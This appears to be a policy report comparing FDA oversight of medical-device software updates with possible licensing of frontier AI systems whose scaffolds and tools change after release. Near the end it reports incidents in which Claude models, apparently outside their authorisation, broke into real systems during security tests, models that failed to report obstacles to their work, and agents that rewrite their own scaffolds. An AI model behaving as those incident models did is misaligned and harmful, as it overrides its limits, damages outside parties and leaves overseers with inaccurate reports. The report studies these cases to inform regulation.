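Tidepool Loop runs on an iPhone, a general-purpose product whose operating system Apple can change without FDA's permission. FDA deals with this through special controls on the controller. The controller's maker must specify what a host device must be able to do and have a strategy for ensuring that the host meets those specifications. Tidepool tested its app on iPhones, including their wireless connections. It also gave FDA a list of all the software in the device, including open-source and off-the-shelf components, with each component's version and whether it was still supported.

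FDA's general policy on off-the-shelf software covers generally available software whose development the device manufacturer does not fully control. The manufacturer may use such software but remains responsible for the safety and effectiveness of the finished device. If an operating-system update made Tidepool Loop miss glucose readings, Tidepool would still be responsible, even though another company had written the update.

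A product can also combine medical and non-medical functions. Suppose the mole program's maker adds a tool for booking appointments. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, FDA may not regulate the tool as a device merely because it shares a product with one. Under its 2020 policy on products with multiple functions, the agency may still assess whether the tool could increase risk or make the device perform worse. For example, FDA could check whether the tool slows down the image analysis or attaches a photograph to the wrong patient's record, but it would have no reason to check whether the tool finds convenient appointments.

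A regulator of frontier models could take the same approach to ordinary browsers, databases and command lines. Their makers would not need a licence, though customters might ask them for version information and advance notice of changes. The integrator or developer responsible for the licensed system would have to show how each tool affected it. But the regulator would need to ask a broader question than FDA, which mainly looks at whether an unregulated function could interfere with the medical one. A browser that does not interfere with a coding agent could still let it carry out attacks that it could not attempt in a closed workspace.

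## How well has the medical system worked in practice?

Congress gave change control plans a legal basis at the end of 2022. Researchers have since counted how many manufacturers have such plans, but know much less about the updates made under them. Evidence on recalls and review times goes back further, but is rarely specific to changes to AI software.

### How many AI devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) used FDA databases to identify 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

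The researchers also checked whether each plan reported four elements. A list of modifications was reported for 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were reported for 72%. The notification plans most often used the label or instructions (70%), and less often the software's own interface (33%) or written messages to users (30%).

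Almarie and colleagues found a much higher rate of use, counting plans for 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. A third count, in the preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers only radiology.

| Study | Devices | With a plan | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices, 2023–2025 | 43 (5.4%) | FDA databases |
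| Almarie and colleagues | 168 AI devices, 2024 | 28 (16.7%) | Plans mentioned in public summaries |
| *Evaluating Transparency* | 870 radiology AI devices, FDA data to April 2026 | 34 (3.9%) | FDA databases checked against public summaries |

Part of the gap between the first two studies probably comes from the number of devices counted. Almarie and colleagues used FDA's list of AI devices as of May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an average of 264 authorisations a year for 2023 to 2025, with 331 in 2025 alone, which leaves an average of about 230 for the other two years. The list was therefore probably missing dozens of devices from 2024. If none of those had a plan, the rate for that year would fall to about 12%.

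The counts of plans also conflict. If FDA authorised 28 in 2024, the total of 43 leaves only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together, yet the preprint found 22 in radiology alone in 2025. The preprint's figures also leave at most 12 radiology plans for all other years combined, but Almarie and colleagues counted 15 for 2024.

FDA's records may partly explain the difference. The preprint's reviewers found that the public database did not match the device's summary for 9 of the 34 devices, and they had to settle each case by hand. A team that relied on the database could miss some plans, and a team that counted every mention could include plans that FDA had not authorised. Nothing published so far shows how much either error contributed, so the difference remains unexplained.

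Even by the highest count, five in six devices had no plan, though use seems to be growing. The 22 radiology plans from 2025 amount to about 9% of that year's radiology clearances, which numbered at least 255 according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

These studies count permissions to make updates under a plan. Manufacturers of 510(k) devices record such updates in their own files, so outsiders can't tell how many of these companies have ever made one.

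### Why so few manufacturers have one

Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process does not seem to shut out newcomers. They concluded that "unidentified barriers" must be holding other companies back.

Almarie and colleagues suspect that manufacturers are unsure what FDA expects. One of the agency's deputy directors partly acknowledged this, saying that more training was needed to apply plans consistently, according to Citeline's *Future PCCP Training Coming In Finalized Documents, FDA DHCoE Deputy Director Says*. If reviewers differ over how much detail a plan needs, a company has reason to let its competitors go first, and Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggested that many might wait.

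Plans also require work before the company has earned anything from the device. Jessica Paulsen, a senior FDA official, advised manufacturers to talk to the agency early and describe their changes in enough detail to give reviewers confidence (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*). A company may therefore spend months designing tests for updates it later decides not to make.

Some useful changes can't be planned. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee their changes when they apply, and that manufacturers' experience in the US shows a plan can be only as flexible as the regulator will accept. One author is from Philips, which makes such devices and would benefit from looser rules, but FDA's own examples support the point about foresight.

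Commercial incentives may matter at least as much. Plans suit retraining, but Wu and colleagues found that companies report new prediction tasks far more often than retraining, so many companies may understand the scheme and still have little use for it. A company that seldom changes its product can also tolerate filing a new 510(k) instead, since the median 510(k) for an AI device in 2024 took 151 days.

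### Fibresolve, version 2

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a change made under a change control plan. Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF but need different treatment. When a scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is risky for people whose lungs are already damaged. FDA authorised Fibresolve and its change control plan together in 2024, through the De Novo route.

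Version 1 used only the CT scan. For version 2, the company added a second neural network, a vision transformer, which relates every region of the scan to every other region. This network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the results of the two networks. If any of the added inputs is missing, it uses version 1.

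This was a larger change than retraining an existing network, and it would very likely have needed a new submission under the ordinary rules. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same targets as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of 10 percentage points for each measure.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Specialists from several fields had agreed on each diagnosis, and tissue samples were available for about 95% of patients.

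| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 recognised 37 of the 83 IPF patients, up from 34, and wrongly flagged 26 patients without IPF, down from 29. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them.

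Both intervals include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. It does show that version 2 is unlikely to be much worse, which is all the plan required. The 10-point margin was generous for a program that caught only 41% of cases, because it would have allowed a fall to just above 31%, a loss of nearly a quarter of the patients the program used to recognise. But the size of the margin did not affect this result, because version 2 would also have passed with a margin of 2 points.

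The gain was also uneven. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% and specificity from 82.5% to 84.5%. The added information did not help with patients whose breathing was still good, who are the hardest to diagnose from a scan. Each version detected only 11.8% of IPF cases in this group.

The study's main weakness is that it reused the patients on whom Imvaria had validated version 1. None of them were in the training data, which rules out the most obvious way of inflating the result. However, the company already knew how version 1 had performed on this group, and the comparison can't show how version 2 handles new patients. The cases came from two US centres between 2005 and 2018, so today's scanners and patients may differ. If Imvaria tests later versions on the same 300 people, the results will become less reliable each time.

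Imvaria's staff took part in the study, and the software's full design is proprietary. The researchers argue that testing on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. That is true, and this efficiency is much of a plan's appeal, but relying on a fixed set makes the choice of cases very important. A company is also more likely to publish an update that went well than one that failed, so Fibresolve is better evidence that a plan can work than of how plans usually turn out.

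### An update that radiologists rejected

A hospital in Cleveland had a worse experience. Its software measured calcium in the heart's arteries, which doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease, on scans taken to screen for lung cancer. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system under FDA's framework for change control plans, and promoted it for better diagnostic performance and detection of stents. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports what radiologists found when they ran both versions on scans from 110 patients in November 2025.

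Version 1.4 found eight of the ten known stents, while version 1.3 had found none, which supported the vendor's claim about stents. But in patients without stents, version 1.4 lowered the average calcium score by 36%, from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal risk, and one moved from severe to minimal. The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases and stopped relying on the new one.

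These results come from a conference presentation about one hospital. The radiologists compared the two versions with each other and with their own judgement, which is weaker evidence than comparing both with an independent measurement of calcium. Even so, the same scan can now put a patient in a different risk category, and a doctor who trusts a score that is too low might not offer treatment. A plan's tests should cover unintended effects like this one, so the vendor either missed the shift or judged it acceptable.

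The hospital noticed the problem because it could run the old and new versions side by side. Many others probably would not have noticed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive testing before adoption or monitoring afterwards. Even then, the Cleveland radiologists could not simply switch back to the old version and had to work with the vendor on what to do next.

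### Recalls and missing reports

FDA has long had evidence that software changes can lead to device recalls. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) describes the agency's analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. FDA attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change made after the software first went on sale.

This is a strong argument for regulating changes, but the 79% figure is old and easy to misread. FDA counted recalls and not the updates that went smoothly, so the figure does not mean that 79% of changes were harmful. A program on sale for ten years also has many more chances to pick up a fault from an update than it had at launch.

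More recent work covers AI devices but does not separate faults in the original product from faults in later versions. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, an average of three each. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that the original testing missed faults, although a hasty first update could also lead to an early recall.

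The study found recalls for only about 6% of devices. That could mean most AI devices work well, or that nobody notices when they don't. Manufacturers must report injuries to FDA, but *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. Suppose an update lowers the mole program's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Each doctor still learns of a missed cancer only occasionally, and may not learn of it until months later. Detecting the decline requires comparing results across many patients, which the rules on reporting individual injuries don't require anyone to do.

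Outsiders trying to make the comparison would often lack a baseline. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* describes a study of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023 that found a similar gap in safety information. Plans have not filled that gap so far. The radiology preprint found that public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring of performance or specify how much drift would trigger retraining.

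Enforcement can also be slow. FDA's warning letter to Nihon Kohden came almost four years after the software update it concerned. A company that broke an authorised plan might be even harder to catch, because FDA would not expect a submission from it.

### Assessing companies instead of products

Before Congress created change control plans, FDA tried another way to handle frequent software updates. In 2017, it began the Software Precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Tidepool, which later made the insulin controller described above. Under the program, FDA would assess how a company handled patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it tended to find problems before they caused harm. A company that did well could release lower-risk software after a shorter review or none, and would then monitor how the software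 performed in use.

This approach is attractive for software that changes every few weeks, because a good development process lasts longer than any one version. But the statute requires FDA to judge each device, and the agency could not judge the manufacturer instead, so it had to run the pilot alongside its existing routes. When FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that such an approach would need a change in the law.

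Congress changed the law three months later, but section 515C was narrower because it still ties FDA's approval to a particular device. Some of the pilot's ideas survived. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, a paper on the governance of digital health technologies, describes FDA's later action plan for AI software as an evolution of the pilot's company-based approach. FDA's interest in a manufacturer's quality system when it reviews a plan reflects some of the same thinking.

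Part of the industry tried again in October 2025, petitioning FDA to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review. According to the American College of Radiology, the proposal would have let a manufacturer with one cleared device launch similar ones without a submission, within limits, if it monitored them after release. FDA refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, and said that earlier clearances did not remove the need for review. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a further Federal Register notice on exemptions for these devices on September 16, so the matter may not be settled.

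FDA's reasoning applies beyond radiology. Trusting a company to update its product without review is safer when someone can quickly detect a bad update, and the evidence on recalls and adverse events gives little assurance that anyone would. The agency is still willing to experiment on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that in a pilot called TEMPO, makers of digital health devices can ask FDA to waive some premarket requirements while they collect data from actual use.

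### Review times and staff

A plan's value depends partly on how long the manufacturer would otherwise wait. In the first half of 2026, the average 510(k) took about 156 days, about a week longer than in 2025, according to figures from the investment bank BTIG reported by MedTech Dive. The average premarket approval took about 599 days, up from 402, though a few very slow cases accounted for much of the increase. For AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 through De Novo requests, the median was 372 days.

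If the mole program's maker retrained its model every six months and filed a new 510(k) each time, each version would wait about five months for clearance, and doctors would receive it when the next version was nearly ready.

FDA looks faster by its own measure, which leaves out the time it spends waiting for companies to answer questions, whereas BTIG counted the whole period. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that the agency decided 71 of 73 premarket applications from fiscal year 2025 within its goal of 180 days, with 13 others still pending. But FDA missed its goal for the total time taken by 510(k)s filed in fiscal year 2024, and that total includes the time companies take to respond. Better applications from companies might therefore save as much time as more staff at FDA.

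FDA's device centre received 21,780 submissions in 2025, about 5% more than the year before. The centre had 2,260 employees in 2024 and then lost about 22% of them, according to a ProPublica report cited by MedTech Dive. That would leave fewer than 1,800. The first large cut, of about 200 people in April 2025, mainly affected administrative staff and spared reviewers. This may help explain why the centre kept authorising devices at its usual pace but published only 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38. Slower guidance could matter as much as slower reviews to companies unsure how to write a change control plan.

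Manufacturers pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return FDA agrees to goals for speed. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would lower the goal for the average 510(k) from 128 days to 112, MedTech Dive reports. The draft would also drop the current agreement's hiring targets, according to Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*. Instead, FDA would have to report regularly how many people work at its device centre, a figure it left out of the centre's annual report for 2025.

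## How much can scaffolds and tools change what a model can do?

A change control plan depends on predicting what a change will do. Predicting the effect of the coding agent's browser and memory requires knowing how much scaffolds and tools usually add to what a model can do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model and estimated how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. For most of the techniques, it was more than five times the original amount. Models and scaffolds have changed a great deal since then, and newer studies measure the effect directly by running one model in several scaffolds.

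### Five ways a scaffold adds capability

A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, controls what the model sees, how its actions run and when the work ends, according to *MedicalHarness* (2026). Through these controls, it can help a model in at least five ways.

The simplest change is better prompting, such as telling a coding agent to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. Wording now matters little on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one open model on 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Epoch AI adds that prompts can matter much more when a model works as an agent.

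Planning and retry loops let the model work in steps. In the basic loop, called ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. A more elaborate scaffold might have one copy of the model write a plan, another carry it out and a third review the work. How the scaffold reports errors to the model also matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 moments when something went wrong in an agent's work and found that the model itself started the response in 180. But a model can respond only to a failure it can see. One scaffold, PI, set no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a last command that never finished, and the model got no signal that anything was wrong.

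Memory helps because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. During a long job, the scaffold can summarise earlier work or bring back saved notes. Without this, the coding agent might repeat an experiment that failed two hours earlier.

Tools supply facts or let the model act, so they can make an otherwise impossible task possible. A better prompt can make success more likely, but it can't let a model without an internet connection download a file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an example from biology. Models with web access can find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in laboratories, even from general instructions. At the time of the report, they still struggled to design a whole plasmid.

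Finally, a scaffold can have the model make several attempts, score them and pick the best. Suppose the coding agent fixes a bug in 20% of attempts. With five independent attempts and a perfect test for choosing among them, its chance of success rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the scaffold can only choose at random, the chance stays at 20%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason and real tests miss errors, so the gain usually falls between these two cases. It may be large for breaking into computers, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked.

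Some of that last gain comes from extra computation, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that extra computation alone can raise measured capability. Running parallel copies or retraining on agents' transcripts would bring further gains.

### The same model in different scaffolds

One of the largest differences between scaffolds was found by accident on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models in standard scaffolds, had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried the model in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. The leaderboard's team confirmed the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting the grading of nine tasks raised the score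 to 95%, but that further increase was not due to the scaffold.

Other researchers have made such comparisons deliberately. Li and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of tasks, including 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* both report results on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

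| Model | Task | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) | *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, level 2 | 56% (ReAct) | 84% (planner, actor and rater) | Starace |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 30.2% (PI) | 57.1% (OpenHands) | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% (OpenHands) | 60.3% (PI) | Li and colleagues |
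| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | Center for AI Safety |

In the two Terminal-Bench rows, switching from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude Opus 5's score by about 27 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11. Astra's gain is only seven more tasks out of 63, so much of it could be chance. Claude's drop is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

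Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault between the model and its provider, and shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap does not measure the effect of planning and review alone. Most of the other comparisons replace the whole scaffold, which shows that the scaffold matters but not which part of it.

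The choice of scaffold can change the cost more than the score. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in the PI scaffold at $4.66 a task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three scaffolds. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in leaderboard data that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price.

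With $1,000, an attacker could pay for about 50 attempts at a task at $19.94 each, or about 215 at $4.66. A regulator that looked only at success rates would miss this difference.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed seem scarcer for cyber tasks, which may matter most to a regulator. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work and let them process up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost about $10. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI varied the limit but not the scaffold, and says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

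### When a simple scaffold does just as well

Claude Opus 4.5 did better on CORE-Bench with a polished product than with a basic loop, but that advantage does not always hold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop on the same model. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples.

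METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct them as they work, whereas its tests run unattended. Its versions of the two products also had some minor flaws. Even so, the result suggests that the jump on CORE-Bench partly reflects how poorly the older scaffold suited Claude Opus 4.5. A new scaffold appears to add more when the one it replaces was weak.

Research tasks gave a similar result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in AI research and development, using Claude Code, each model's own scaffold and an open-source one. When the best of three attempts counted, no model's score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of the three attempts varied slightly more, by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistently the models worked.

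Sometimes a newer model removes a scaffold's advantage. The CORE-Bench scaffold that held back Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten Claude Code by almost 10 points with the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The leaderboard's team suspects that the scaffold's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one, or that Anthropic had tuned the newer model to work well in Claude Code. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on the software test SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a basic loop. The gap has since shown signs of closing, although AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test has become too easy.

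Replacing the model can also matter more than improving the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The survey concludes that a few well-designed tools can do nearly as well as a scaffold with many features.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. If they did, a regulator could expect the problem to fade. On SWE-bench Pro, switching to Codex added about 15 points for GPT-5.4 nano, 12 for the mini version and only 4 for the full model. Starace found the same pattern on GAIA's easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 3 for its largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest model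 gaining most. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not when only full marks counted.

One explanation is that a strong model needs no help with easy tasks but can still benefit from help with tasks near the limit of its ability. If so, scaffolds will probably continue to matter for the hazardous tasks that the best models can't yet do reliably.

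### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

People wrote all the scaffolds described so far. A coding agent can also edit its own scaffold, since a scaffold is software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this while the model's weights stay frozen. It starts with one simple agent that has a command line and a file editor, and then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few successors.
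2. That agent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves familiar improvements, such as viewing a file by line numbers and having a model choose the best of several attempts.

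These gains are real but overstate how much the system achieved. The first agent was intentionally basic, and according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 49.0% on this kind of task in a scaffold built by people. The system had therefore automated work that engineers could already do, without going far beyond it. Picking the best of many agents also selects partly for luck. The winning agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but almost a third of its apparent gain disappeared on the full test.

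The improved scaffold also worked with models that were not used to create it. It raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19% to 59.5%. A scaffold that one company develops for one model could thus raise the scores of other models without their developers doing anything.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people still fixed the rules for choosing and testing agents. Later systems have loosened this arrangement:

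- The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by the promise of its whole line of descendants, and not only by its own score.
- Live-SWE-Agent, covered by the same survey, changes its tools while it is working on a task.
- Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

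Live-SWE-Agent would be the hardest of these to fit into a licence modelled on device law, because it builds new tools in the middle of a job, when a reviewer has no chance to test them before they are used. A medical algorithm that keeps learning in the clinic poses a similar problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be easier to license because it produces separate versions and records how each one arose, so a reviewer could test the latest before anyone used it.

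### The same model behaving differently

A scaffold can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold added a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy itself. Another model did about equally well in all five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differed by less than 5 percentage points, so looking only at the average would have hidden most of the difference for qwen3.8-flash-next.

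OpenAI found a similar effect in its own product, Codex. The models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The instructions are part of Codex, not the models, so an integrator that builds its own scaffold might have to discover the problem and write its own fix.

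A tool can also make harmless conduct harmful. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

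Anthropic tested how much the models' surroundings explained their behaviour by restarting them from points in the original records and editing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often after Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore blames the models' reckless and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

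Other software around the model could have prevented much of the harm. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in security tests. Anthropic later found that the filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

The written description of these tests was also wrong about the connection. A regulator that reviewed the baseline configuration on paper would have seen a closed workspace, just as Anthropic did. It would have had to test the network to discover the mistake.

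### How large and how predictable are the gains?

Changing the scaffold can make almost no difference to a model's score or move it by more than 30 points. The biggest differences tend to involve a scaffold that suits the model badly. Differences between good scaffolds are often smaller but still large enough to matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked for unsolvable tasks, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

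The effect of a scaffold is hard to predict. Starace registered four hypotheses before running any tests. The broadest, that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's score by 10 points or more, was correct. The hypothesis that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold failed on the harder questions. Having several roles helped Anthropic's models, as expected, but did not clearly help the others, and planning first did not give the expected improvement in reading files. Li and colleagues found that the best scaffold for four of the five models they tested changed from one set of tasks to another.

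A developer therefore can't test one model in one scaffold and assume that the result holds for the next model, or for an integrator's version. Gundlach and colleagues suggest estimating a system's maximum capability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best score. That score would still be a minimum, because someone may build a better scaffold later. It would also become outdated as testing methods improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that unchanged models scored significantly higher after a major upgrade to the group's scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

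The choice of test scaffold could decide whether a system gets a licence. Suppose the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks had been hazardous and the regulator had set a capability ceiling, requiring systems to score below 40%. Claude Opus 5 would have passed in PI, with 30%, and failed in OpenHands, with 57%.

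## Do rules for frontier AI already cover changes after release?

Some rules for AI already require a new assessment when a system changes after release. Most of these rules depend on how much training a developer does, what a system is for, or when a model first reaches the public. Adding a browser and memory to the coding agent changes none of those things. The main exception is an EU code of practice, whose signatories agree to consider the software around their models.

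### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that people build with them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those classed as high-risk. These include safety components of some regulated products, and systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

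Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with its current user. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose.

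A new scaffold could meet this test. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance. Schnurr recommends that official guidance also mention external tools, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but urges the Commission to leave routine updates alone. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

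One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use the system to assess employees for promotion, and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different demographic groups.
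- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar definition of substantial modification, and the Commission's draft guidance on it suggests how to judge such cases. According to Schnurr, under the guidance it matters whether an update creates new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or severity of a known risk. Giving an agent a browser would probably create new ways to attack it, because web pages can contain hostile instructions. But the Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about keeping products secure, so its test may not cover a tool that makes an agent better at attacking other systems.

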